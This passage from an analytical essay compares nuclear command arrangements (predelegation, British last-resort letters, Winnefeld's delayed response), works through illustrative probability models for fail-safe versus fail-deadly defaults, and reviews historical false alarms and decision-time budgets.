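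Eisenhower wanted commanders to be able to respond quickly if an attack killed him or broke his communications. He accepted the risk because he thought Soviet leaders would not make decisions that destroyed their own country. But he worried about loose wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He had officials tighten the drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

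The instructions went well beyond retaliation for a nuclear strike, because they did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. Burr gives the example of a sudden advance into West Germany by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. If its tanks and artillery overwhelmed American troops there, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The case for a conditional default depends on an enemy who tries to escape retaliation by destroying the command system, so it gives much weaker support to letting a general start a nuclear war because he is losing a conventional one.

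Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret, so, like Perimeter, it could not deter an enemy. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. Historians first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s.

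Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's predelegation orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, which covered the first release of documents in 1998. Its unnamed sources said that some elements of predelegation still existed that year, and a White House official declined to comment.

### A rocket that carried an order

Giving a general authority to launch achieves little if his order can't reach the missiles. From 1963 to 1991 the United States had a backup way to send that order, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes a rocket that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. During a nuclear attack, the Air Force could fire it on a low path through space over the missile fields, and it would broadcast the launch order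 to the crews and equipment below.

The rockets did much the same job as Perimeter's command rockets, but no sensor or broken link set them off. Somebody had to decide to launch and then choose to send the order by rocket. If everyone with authority was dead, the rockets would have stayed on the ground. Predelegation increased the number of people who could order a launch, and the rockets gave them another way to send the order.

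Minuteman missile crews still work with a device that people sometimes mistake for a dead hand. As The War Zone explained in 2020, the launch equipment prompts the crew every six hours. If they don't answer within ten minutes, the equipment treats them as dead and can then accept a launch command from an airborne command post. The missiles still hold until someone outside sends a valid order. Robert Hopkins, a historian and retired Air Force pilot, added that no such aircraft was in the air waiting to reply, and that a missed prompt only leads to further inquiries.

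### Winnefeld's delayed response

The letters and predelegation both rest on decisions made before any attack. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Under this policy, the president could decide during an attack without having to launch at once.

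Winnefeld argues that a president under time pressure could fail by doubting a true warning and not responding, or by believing a false one and launching missiles that nobody can recall. After watching many exercises, he thinks a president is very likely to be uncertain in those minutes. He blames part of the danger on the belief that the only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing.

Under his proposal, a response would go like this:

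1. Sensors report an attack, and the president is not sure whether it is real.
2. The president orders a response that will begin a few hours later. Submarines, surviving land-based missiles and bombers that took off straight away would carry it out.
3. If the report turns out to be false, the command network is still intact, and the president uses it to cancel the response before it begins.
4. If the attack is real and the president survives in contact with the forces, the president can change the response in light of the damage.
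5. If the attack is real and the president is dead, the forces carry out the original order.

A president who was certain could still order an immediate launch. Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about the delayed option so that they have less reason to hope a quick strike on Washington could prevent retaliation. He says it differs from Russia's Dead Hand because the president stays in control.

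His design is default-to-hold until the president gives the order and default-to-launch afterwards. The forces then act unless a cancellation arrives, without having to establish that the president has died. If an enemy kills the president before the order, the design doesn't help, and he himself says it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor.

Winnefeld admits one way his proposal could start a war by mistake. It would take a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command network in peacetime or the sudden incapacity of a president with no successor available. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, and he is surely right if the events are unrelated. But they might be related. He mentions that a false warning could come from a cyberattack, and an attacker who can fake a warning might also be able to disrupt the network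 that would carry the cancellation.

The option could also make presidents quicker to give an order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president would order an immediate launch in 5 percent of serious false warnings, but a delayed response in 50 percent of them because it seems reversible. The delayed option then leads to fewer mistaken launches only if cancellation fails less than 10 percent of the time. A well-built system should meet that standard easily, but Winnefeld does not explain how a submarine that missed the cancellation would find out about it. If the forces also needed evidence that nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil, as in the Strategic Air Command instructions, a lost cancellation after a false alarm would not be enough to cause a launch.

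### The three arrangements compared

| | Letters of last resort | Eisenhower's predelegation | Winnefeld's delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The prime minister, who may leave it to the commander or an ally | A senior commander, within conditions the president has set | The president |
| When? | On taking office | The president sets conditions in peacetime, and the commander decides during the attack | Within minutes of a warning |
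| On what evidence of silence? | The crew's own checks, reportedly including radio broadcasts | No contact with higher authority, or no time to make it | No cancellation within a few hours |
| Who can still stop it? | The commander, and presumably any surviving authority who makes contact in time | The commander, or the president once contact returns | The president, or presumably a successor, while the network works |

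Before acting, the British crew and Eisenhower's commanders would have to notice that they could not reach anyone. In Winnefeld's proposal, the forces could not tell a broken link from a deliberate decision to let the order stand. But his proposal leaves the choice of response with the president, while predelegation gives it to a general, and a British prime minister may leave it to a naval officer who has been underwater for weeks.

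### When delegation comes too early

Arceneaux, a political scientist, gives the best reason to worry about conditional arrangements. He sorts nuclear states by whether they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. He calls the early-crisis arrangement conditional control. His term is narrower than "conditional default", which a government could also set to change late, after a confirmed nuclear attack.

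He argues that delegating early in a crisis makes nuclear war more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. Making weapons ready can look like preparation for an attack. It also gives military officers more influence when political leaders may be trying to calm the crisis, and it happens when everyone is most likely to misread events.

His main example is Russia. If President Vladimir Putin felt threatened in the war in Ukraine, he might have warheads moved from central storage to bases with missiles and aircraft. Western intelligence could see the move and conclude that Russia was about to use the warheads. If NATO or Ukraine then attacked the weapons, Russian commanders would have a strong reason to fire them before losing them. North Korea, which fears a sudden attack on its leadership, might act similarly. China has historically kept warheads apart from missiles and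 under political supervision until late in a crisis. Arceneaux considers this safer for everyone, but it leaves China less able to respond to a surprise attack.

He supports the argument with descriptions of three countries, one of them notoriously hard to study, rather than with a record of past crises. The mechanism is still convincing, and it affects the three arrangements very differently.

Predelegation looks like the worst of these arrangements, especially in Europe. Arceneaux warns that, to avoid being overrun, a commander may use nuclear weapons without permission. Eisenhower's instructions could have given the commander that permission in advance if the assault was large enough and nobody could consult the president in time.

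The British letters largely avoid the problem because nothing has to move in a crisis, so an enemy sees no change and has no new reason to strike first. A submarine hidden in the Atlantic is also in no danger of being overrun. But British crews always have missiles that are ready to fire and have no coded locks, which exposes Britain to the risks of accidents and unauthorized use that Arceneaux associates with peacetime delegation.

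Under Winnefeld's proposal, the president would not delegate the choice of response, so most of Arceneaux's argument does not apply. But some American bombers would take off immediately, and an adversary who had not attacked would see no apparent reason for it. The adversary could misunderstand the takeoffs during the same hours that the proposal gains for the president.

### Orders that outlast their circumstances

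The other main objection is that an old order may not fit the war that happens. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is a study for Congress of how to give a president more time. It recommends that the United States keep the ability to launch promptly and make its forces and communications better able to survive an attack. It also recommends preparing a handbook for nuclear crises, but warns that "it is impossible to predict the precise circumstances" in which a president would consider nuclear use. The handbook would therefore set out information and procedures, not fixed answers.

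They add that the American command network was designed for a massive surprise attack, while a long conventional war with limited nuclear use is now more likely. The British letters are written for use after total destruction. A commander whose letter orders retaliation still needs to know whom to retaliate against, and the crew may know only that they have lost contact with Britain. The attack may have been an accident, or the United States may already have destroyed the enemy. By the time anyone opens the letter, deterrence has failed, and retaliating might kill millions of people without protecting anyone.

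Last-resort letters can become outdated, but there are partial remedies. A prime minister can replace the letters at any time, and Britain has changed prime ministers so often in recent years that few letters have been in force for long. The prime minister can also leave the decision to the submarine commander, who will know more about the war than the prime minister did when writing the letter. But the commander may not know much more, and would have to make a political decision with no authority from voters or ministers except the sealed letter.

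Eisenhower's instructions adapt better in one respect, because the general who uses them can see what is happening and choose the response. But their conditions can still go out of date. They treated the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy, and the two countries fell out badly during the 1960s. If Eisenhower's successors kept that wording, it described an alliance that no longer existed in practice.

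Winnefeld's order would be only hours old and would concern an attack that sensors had reported, but the president has to give it within minutes, without the calm a prime minister has on taking office. A president who survives can correct a bad choice, but if the president dies, the forces carry out a response based on the earliest and least reliable reports, even if it has since become clear that the missiles came from a different country.

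## Which failure counts as the safe one

British submarine crews, Eisenhower's commanders and the forces in Winnefeld's proposal would all have to decide what to do when they heard nothing, and they could err by launching when there was no attack or by doing nothing when there was one. Engineers design trains to fail into a harmless state, but that rule doesn't settle which error to prefer here, because people disagree about which is less harmful.

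An engineer who calls "no launch" the safe state starts from a list of things that go wrong. Cables break, chips fail, officers fall asleep, and somebody loads the wrong tape. Nearly all of these faults have innocent causes. If the force holds fire, none of them kills anybody, and technicians can look for the fault the next morning. A nuclear attack is also on the list, but it is far rarer than the other entries.

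This reasoning works for trains partly because automatic brakes do not make drivers more likely to have heart attacks. An enemy, however, can study what a nuclear force does when its leaders fall silent, and may be more willing to attack if the force does nothing. The choice of a safe state can therefore change how likely the emergency is.

Deterrence theorists care most about what the enemy expects. Lindsay describes the basic paradox of deterrence, in which governments try to prevent war by threatening to use weapons that are too dangerous to use. If such threats keep the peace, the dangerous failure is any that lets an attacker hope to escape punishment. A force that retaliates even after losing its leaders removes that hope, so a theorist may call a fail-deadly design the safe one.

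The engineer judges the system after something has gone wrong, and the theorist judges it beforehand. Schwartz and Horowitz rely on the same difference when they argue that it may be irrational to use nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back, but that it may be rational to threaten their use. A design can look right at one time and wrong at the other, so each needs its own calculation.

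### One machine, two labels

Two rival governments can agree on every technical fact about a retaliation system and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they stand to lose different things. A failure to retaliate is a loss for the country that owns the system, but it does no harm to the rival and may save millions of lives. A mistaken launch kills the rival's people first, so the rival has good reason to call the system dangerous.

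Whether a default counts as safe also depends on the alternative. Perimeter looks alarming compared with a force that waits for orders, but less so compared with one that launches on warning, which is why some Western analysts have preferred it. Barrett also mentions Russian analysts who thought that developing the system further could ease Russia's worries about whether its forces would survive a first strike. An American who thought Russia would otherwise launch on warning might welcome that.

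*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, warns that a government may misjudge how much risk its adversary will take to strengthen its own deterrent, which makes accidental or inadvertent escalation more likely. It adds that a country facing a stronger conventional army might see an open threat of automated retaliation as a way to keep a war limited. The stronger country could easily read this threat as preparation for a nuclear war.

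*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes Perimeter as an outsider would, as a commitment that is dangerous for the same reason it is credible, because once triggered, it would leave little chance to override it or calm things down. That criticism fits the fully automatic design that Soviet engineers proposed better than the system most accounts describe, in which a few officers in a bunker made the final decision. But an American planner could not have known which one the Soviet Union had built.

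### After the alarm

The choice after an alarm comes down to how likely the attack is and how bad each mistake would be. Let P be the probability that the attack is real. Let Lw be the loss from a wrongful launch and Ld the loss from failed retaliation, meaning that the attack was real and nobody answered it. Launching has an expected loss of (1 − P) × Lw, because it is a mistake only if there is no attack. Holding has an expected loss of P × Ld. Launching is preferable only if

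P > Lw ÷ (Lw + Ld).

The evidence determines P, the probability that an attack is under way. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Suppose the odds that an attack, rather than a harmless outage, caused the trouble the system has registered are 1 to 100,000. The system then finds that every link to the leadership is dead. Most harmless outages leave some links working, so total silence might be 100 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless outage. Multiplying the original odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives new odds of 1 to 1,000, so a harmless outage is still 1,000 times as likely as an attack.

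Next, the sensors register a nuclear explosion on the country's own soil. If that reading is 10,000 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless outage, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, and P is about 0.91.

Whether 0.91 is high enough depends on the losses. If a wrongful launch is 20 times as bad as failed retaliation, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95, and the system should hold. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and it should launch. The answer changes when a wrongful launch is ten times as bad. Two people who accept the same sensor data and probabilities could still disagree about the default because one puts that ratio at 5 and the other at 15.

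Lw is easier to describe. A wrongful launch kills people in a country that had not attacked, and probably brings a nuclear reply. Ld is harder to describe because the attack has already happened, and holding fire loses only what retaliation could still achieve. Retaliation might destroy weapons the enemy has held back, or discourage another government from attacking later. Some people also think the attackers deserve retaliation, although most of those killed would be civilians who had no part in the decision to attack.

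Someone who finds none of this persuasive should set Ld at zero, which raises the threshold to 1, so no amount of evidence can justify launching. A country with submarines that can fire next week should also set Ld low, because holding now only delays its retaliation. Setting Lw and Ld equal requires believing that leaving an attack unanswered does as much additional harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That is hard to believe unless Ld includes the value of deterrence, which doesn't belong there because deterrence has already failed by the time anyone needs the formula.

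A better reply from defenders of default-to-launch is that the starting odds are too low, because leaders would switch on a dead-man system only in a crisis, when an attack is more likely than usual. The table shows how much the result changes with the starting odds and the other inputs.

| Change to the illustration | Odds of attack | P | If Lw is 20 times Ld | If Lw equals Ld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
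| None | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | Hold | Launch |
| Starting odds of 1 to 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | Launch | Launch |
| Starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Hold | No difference |
| Silence only doubles the odds, because one event caused both signals | 1 to 5 | 0.17 | Hold | Hold |

In a crisis the starting odds of an attack might rise tenfold, enough to turn "hold" into "launch" even for someone who thinks a wrongful launch is 20 times worse than a wrongful hold. But a crisis also overloads networks and invites interference with them, so harmless or ambiguous silences become more common and each one is weaker evidence of an attack. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

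The last row has the largest effect. The original calculation multiplied the two ratios as if silence and an explosion were independent evidence, but one bomb can cause both, as in Barrett's scenario of a terrorist bomb in Moscow. Once the sensors have registered a real explosion, silence is almost as likely after a terrorist bomb or an accident as after an enemy attack, so it adds very little evidence of an enemy attack.

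### When the backup lines meet

In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one fault disables several parts that the designers assumed were independent. The American warning network had such a failure in November 1961, which Fryklund (1962) reported the following spring in the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare*.

At about five in the morning, a signal board at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters in Omaha showed a fault at the radar stations that watched the Arctic for missiles. Officers knew that an enemy might well destroy those stations first. They tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. If an attack had begun, missiles could have been 15 minutes away.

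An attack and an equipment fault both seemed unlikely to the officers. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but no intelligence pointed to Soviet preparations for a strike, and analysts believed that the Soviet Union had so few missiles and bombers that a strike would only wound the United States and guarantee the Soviet Union's own destruction. The network had duplicate circuits that, in theory, could not all fail at once. General Thomas Power, the commander, ordered the alert bombers to get ready to take off. A little over four minutes later the lines came back, and both the radar stations and Colorado Springs were intact.

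The backup lines all ran through one point. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, which relies on Sagan where sources disagree, places that point at a relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation, attributes the failure to an AT&T switch in the same state. The accounts also differ on whether Omaha had lost contact with two radar stations or three, but they agree that a single fault cut every route.

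This mistake about independence could easily have produced near-certainty about an attack. The earlier starting odds were 1 to 100,000. If four separate lines each had a 1 percent chance of failing in a harmless outage, all four would fail together in only one such outage in 100 million. If an attack were sure to cut them all, silence would raise the odds of an attack to 1,000 to 1. But if the four lines shared a relay station, and one harmless outage in 1,000 disabled it, the same silence would raise the odds to only about 1 to 100. The two answers differ only because of the wiring, which the officers did not know about and the equipment had no information about.

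Two things limited the danger in 1961. Power's order moved bombers without sending them to attack, and even if they had taken off, they would have turned back without a further order. The system also had one source of evidence that did not go through Colorado. Phillips reports that headquarters reached a B-52 flying near Thule, Greenland, whose crew radioed the radar stations and confirmed there had been no attack.

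Phillips reports that a reader who had been a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base told him the order first arrived there as the highest level of alert, which would have sent bombers straight to their targets. A correction came before any took off. This is one man's memory, and it contradicts Fryklund's account of the safeguards. If he was right, there was a second dangerous fault that morning, besides the one in Colorado.

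An event outside the warning system can be the shared cause of several failures. On May 23, 1967, a solar storm caused radio and radar interference that affected several American early-warning radars, and officers had less than half an hour to decide whether it was natural or Soviet jamming to hide an attack, according to National Geographic. Extra radars and radios of the same kind would have been little help, since the storm could have disturbed them too.

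### Fifty missiles go quiet

In the early hours of October 23, 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. Their screens showed error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). In an official news story, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, Cronk (2010) traced the trouble to one launch control centre that was transmitting out of turn. Security teams took several hours to physically inspect every site, so for much of the morning the Air Force could not be completely sure that nobody had tampered with the missiles.

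VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*, drawing on Air Force documents obtained by an activist lawyer, traced the fault to a circuit card that had come loose, leaving a gap of a sixteenth of an inch. A maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours earlier. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, who headed the command responsible for the missiles, said contact with all 50 returned once crews had isolated the one faulty centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

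The loss of contact with all 50 missiles could not have been a coincidence of independent failures. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 300 alerts of 24 hours each, he saw contact fail with an individual missile "maybe three or four times", or on roughly 1 percent of alerts. Even if each of the 50 missiles had dropped out on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, all 50 would have done so on the same day about once in 10<sup>100</sup> days.

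Yet it was at least the third such loss in little more than twelve years. VICE News found that the Air Force briefly lost its view of a whole squadron twice in the summer of 1998, the first time while workers were installing new circuit cards. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) cites an Air Force spokesman who said that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Each time 50 missiles suddenly went silent in those years, the cause was innocent. A designer who wanted to treat such silence as a sign of attack would have to account for that record.

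The outage cut contact between launch crews and their missiles, whereas a dead-man system detects a loss of contact between leaders and forces. The missiles were not designed to fire on losing contact, and they did not launch. But Bruce Blair, in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, pointed out that even a force that otherwise holds defaults to launch at one later step. If a missile receives an apparently valid launch order, the equipment waits for a while so that crews can cancel an unauthorized one, and the missile launches if no cancellation comes. During the outage the crews could not have cancelled anything.

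Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario, and the Pentagon dismissed it. Officials stressed that backup systems had worked throughout, including an airborne command post that could have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it. That reassurance mostly addresses the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, while Blair was worried about the "never" side. He thought the whole alert posture was biased toward making sure the missiles could fire. The designers of the cancellation step presumably judged it worse for a broken link to block a real order than to let a false one through.

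### An explosion is better evidence, up to a point

None of these outages involved a nuclear explosion, which a dead-man design would require in addition to silence. In the illustration, the sensor readings accounted for most of the change in the estimated probability of an attack, so their likelihood ratio deserves as much scrutiny as the silence.

In the 1960s the United States had sensors of this kind, called bomb alarms, near cities and bases. Displays at command posts showed green when all was well, yellow when contact failed, and red when an alarm detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, which it could report before the blast destroyed it. According to Phillips, when a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States in November 1965, every alarm in the area should have shown yellow, but wiring errors made two of them, in different cities, show red. The start of a war would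 look roughly like this, with a power cut and two apparent nuclear explosions. The government's emergency planning centre went on full alert, although the military apparently did not.

The fault in the alarms had no visible effect until the power failed, so it appeared when people most needed the alarms to be right. A designer who had tested the sensors only on ordinary days would have greatly overestimated their reliability during an outage.

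The crash near Thule on January 21, 1968 shows how a real explosion could have looked like an attack even if the sensors worked perfectly. Headquarters could check in three ways whether the radar station there was intact: direct radio, a bomb alarm, and a radio relay through a B-52 that circled nearby. That day the B-52 caught fire. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs blew up but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Phillips argues that they could have, because engineers could not yet guarantee that such an accident would not set off the nuclear part of the weapon. The alarm would then have turned red and both radio links would have gone dead, just as in a successful attack on the base and the bomber.

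Perimeter's mix of sensors should prevent a repeat of the 1965 false alarm, since a wiring error is unlikely to imitate every effect of an explosion. It would not help with an accidental nuclear explosion like the one that nearly happened at Thule, because a real explosion produces all those effects whoever causes it. Lindsay recommends using different technologies as well as spare copies, so that one weakness does not affect the whole network. But he warns that such a mixture is much harder to build, and that redundancy costs money and gives people more to process.

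### Before any crisis

A government chooses its default in peacetime, when it has to compare how often each design would lead to disaster over many years. Default-to-launch should make disaster less frequent if it prevents attacks, and more frequent if it adds accidental launches. It also leads to retaliation after some attacks that default-to-hold would leave unanswered, so the choice also depends on the value of retaliation.

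Let A be the yearly chance of an attack under default-to-hold and B the lower chance under default-to-launch. Let K be the harm the attack does, and R the net harm done by retaliating. R is positive for someone who counts the deaths it causes and sees little benefit, and negative for someone who thinks retaliation does more good than harm. Let t be the share of attacks after which the operators are silent, and e the yearly chance of an extra accidental launch. The expected yearly losses are then:

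- default-to-hold: A × (K + (1 − t) × R)
- default-to-launch: B × (K + R) + e × Lw

This example also uses illustrative figures. One attack occurs every 1,000 years under default-to-hold, and the human says nothing after half of all attacks. The harm of an attack is set at 1 and the harm of a mistaken launch at 2, because a mistaken launch devastates the other country and then probably one's own.

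| Net harm of retaliation (R) | Share of attacks that default-to-launch prevents | Loss per 1,000 years, default-to-hold | Loss per 1,000 years, default-to-launch, before accidents | Most accidental launches it can add and still be better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (worthwhile) | 10 percent | 0.90 | 0.72 | One in about 11,000 years |
| 0 (neither good nor bad) | 10 percent | 1.00 | 0.90 | One in 20,000 years |
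| 1 (as bad as the attack) | 10 percent | 1.50 | 1.80 | None |
| 1 (as bad as the attack) | 50 percent | 1.50 | 1.00 | One in 4,000 years |

Even if default-to-launch never fires by mistake, someone who counts enemy deaths equally and sees no good in retaliation would find it worth having only if it prevents more than a quarter of attacks. Below that, the added retaliation kills more people than the added deterrence saves. Someone who thinks retaliation is worthwhile can accept a much smaller deterrent effect. The two could still disagree even if they knew the exact accident rate.

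Default-to-launch also cannot deter more attacks than would otherwise happen. On the figures from the case for default-to-hold, a system that launched on sensor warnings when operators were silent would add one wrongful launch every 200 years. Even if it prevented every attack, it would do worse than default-to-hold in every row of the table. A dead-man design that requires both an explosion and lost communication links, and is switched on only in a crisis, could plausibly stay below one accident in 10,000 years. The argument for default-to-launch is therefore much stronger for dead-man designs than for automated launch on warning.

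How much deterrence default-to-launch adds depends on the country. Schwartz and Horowitz report strong disagreement over whether nuclear threats can force concessions, but they accept that nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory because retaliation is likely. If so, default-to-launch would prevent few further attacks on a country whose well-hidden submarines already make retaliation likely. A country more exposed to a first strike has more to gain, but it would also impose an accident risk on its rivals. If a rival copied the system, the accident rate should include both systems.

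No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody can tell 10 percent fewer attacks from 50 percent fewer. The accident record is also short. In the passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan concludes that American nuclear forces were less safe in the Cold War than people knew, but safer than anyone had a right to expect. Perimeter has gone 41 years since entering service without an accidental launch, but a system that launched by accident once every 14 years on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Perimeter has also probably been switched off for most of that time.

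## How long a veto window must be

The share of cases in which operators are silent depends partly on how long they have to answer, because an answer that arrives after the deadline counts as silence. The comparisons so far have treated this share as fixed. As operators become less able to answer in time, the default goes from rarely mattering to deciding nearly every case.

### Time budgets for a nuclear attack

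Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, follows a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles minute by minute.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 1 to 4 | Warning crews assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and get whichever advisers they can reach on the line |
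| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| 17 to 22 | The war room authenticates the president and sends the order, and crews check it and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads land |

The last American missile launches as the first Russian warhead lands, at minute 27. Detection, assessment and briefing take ten of those minutes, and sending and carrying out the order take another ten. That leaves the president seven minutes to decide, though Blair's 2020 article estimated about six.

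The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis gives a shorter estimate in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, where he says the president would have two or three minutes at best. Part of the difference may come from how much evidence the president wants. In Blair's timeline, American ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waited until minute 15 for that confirmation would have two minutes left, close to Lewis's estimate.

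Estimates also depend on which event they treat as the end of a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, estimates that launching a land-based missile takes two minutes and launching one from a submarine takes 12. A 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019) allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude, where they would presumably be safe from warheads exploding over their silos.

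A missile from a submarine off the American coast arrives much sooner. Lowther and McGiffin put its flight time at 15 minutes. If the submarine fires on a depressed trajectory, a low, flat path that shortens the flight, NTI estimates about ten minutes. Suppose assessment and briefing still take ten minutes, and the president only wants to get an order out of Washington, which takes about three more. A 15-minute flight then leaves two minutes for judgement, and a ten-minute flight is three minutes too short.

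Experts have disagreed about whether anyone could carry out the faster attack. The CIA (1982) saw no Soviet programme for such flights and thought the missiles would need extensive modification or a new design. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could already make such an attack on bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away. Hitting hardened targets such as silos would require a manoeuvring warhead. The threat was therefore mainly to bombers and, presumably, to leaders.

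India and Pakistan have even less time. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that a missile fired between them could arrive in as little as 300 seconds. At best, radar or satellite warning would leave enough time to confirm that the signal was genuine, but none for leaders to confer. NTI estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen would take about seven minutes to reach New Delhi and an Indian Pralay under six to reach Islamabad. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* adds that Pakistan's Ababeel missile releases several warheads, so Indian crews would have more objects to sort out in the same few minutes.

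According to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He is a politician describing an enemy's attack, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The warhead was conventional, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

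Mian and colleagues conclude that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic". That holds only if the government must respond before the missile lands.

### Seconds for an interceptor

A missile-defence crew has to act before impact. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, describes how quickly several defensive systems respond. The Navy's Aegis system goes from detecting a threat to engaging it in seconds. Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells open fire within seconds of radar detection, and systems that protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades work in milliseconds.

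When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, according to ARI. That time included the software's processing and the interceptor's flight. If, hypothetically, processing took one second and the flight took four, the operator would have had less than five seconds to respond.

| Case | Total time | Before a person can decide | To carry out the decision | Left for judgement |
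|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian land-based missile, US launch before impact | 27 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Submarine missile, order sent before impact | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a depressed trajectory | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | None |
| Missile between India and Pakistan | 5 to 7 minutes | Nearly all of it | Not enough time | None |
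| Patriot engagement, partly invented figures | Under 10 seconds | 1 second | 4 seconds | Under 5 seconds |

### How many mistakes a window catches

Whether these budgets give a person enough time depends on how long people take to notice that a proposal is wrong and refuse it. Some see the problem at once, and a few take several times as long as the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has roughly this shape.

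Suppose the median time to a justified refusal is 20 seconds and the spread, called sigma, is 0.6. About two-thirds of refusals then come between 11 and 36 seconds after the proposal. The share that arrive within a window of w seconds is

Φ(ln(w ÷ 20) ÷ 0.6),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the standard function for reading shares off a bell curve. Both inputs are illustrative. The right-hand column below assumes that people need just as long to approve a rightful action as to refuse a wrongful one.

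| Window | Wrongful actions stopped under default-to-launch | Rightful actions lost under default-to-hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 seconds | 12 percent | 88 percent |
| 20 seconds | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 30 seconds | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 60 seconds | 97 percent | 3 percent |

A short window therefore causes errors under either default. Suppose an air-defence battery receives 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong. With a five-second window, default-to-launch fires at all or nearly all of the 20 wrong targets, while default-to-hold lets through about 970 real threats. With a 60-second window, default-to-launch fires at fewer than one wrong target on average, and default-to-hold lets through about 33 real threats. A longer window leaves fewer cases to the default and reduces both kinds of error by the same proportion, but it does not change which default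 is better for the remaining cases. That depends on how common false alarms are and how bad each mistake is. In nuclear warning, every serious alarm of a missile attack so far has been false, so a shortage of time has not yet caused default-to-hold to miss a real attack.

The model assumes that everyone who has enough time reaches the right answer, but experiments on people's trust in machines give reason to doubt this. It also assumes that the operator is watching when the proposal appears, handles one proposal at a time, and can stop the weapon instantly. These assumptions make the model too optimistic. It may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores the possibility that people hurry when they can see a countdown.

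In the formula, the share of wrongful actions caught depends on the ratio of the window to the median. To catch 99 percent of them, the window has to be about four times the median, or 81 seconds here. A crew that needs only five seconds to recognize a mistake could use a window of about 20 seconds.

A rough estimate for the nuclear case can use the same curve, with the same spread and a median of eight minutes, the time warning crews needed in each of Blair's two scariest false alarms. The president's deadline at minute 17 comes 16 minutes after the first satellite report, which is enough time to recognize about 88 percent of false alarms. A submarine missile on a depressed trajectory leaves about six minutes between detection and the last moment for sending an order, enough for about 32 percent. Two alarms are a very thin basis for a median, but the difference between the two cases would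 be large with any plausible figure.

### Ways to lengthen it

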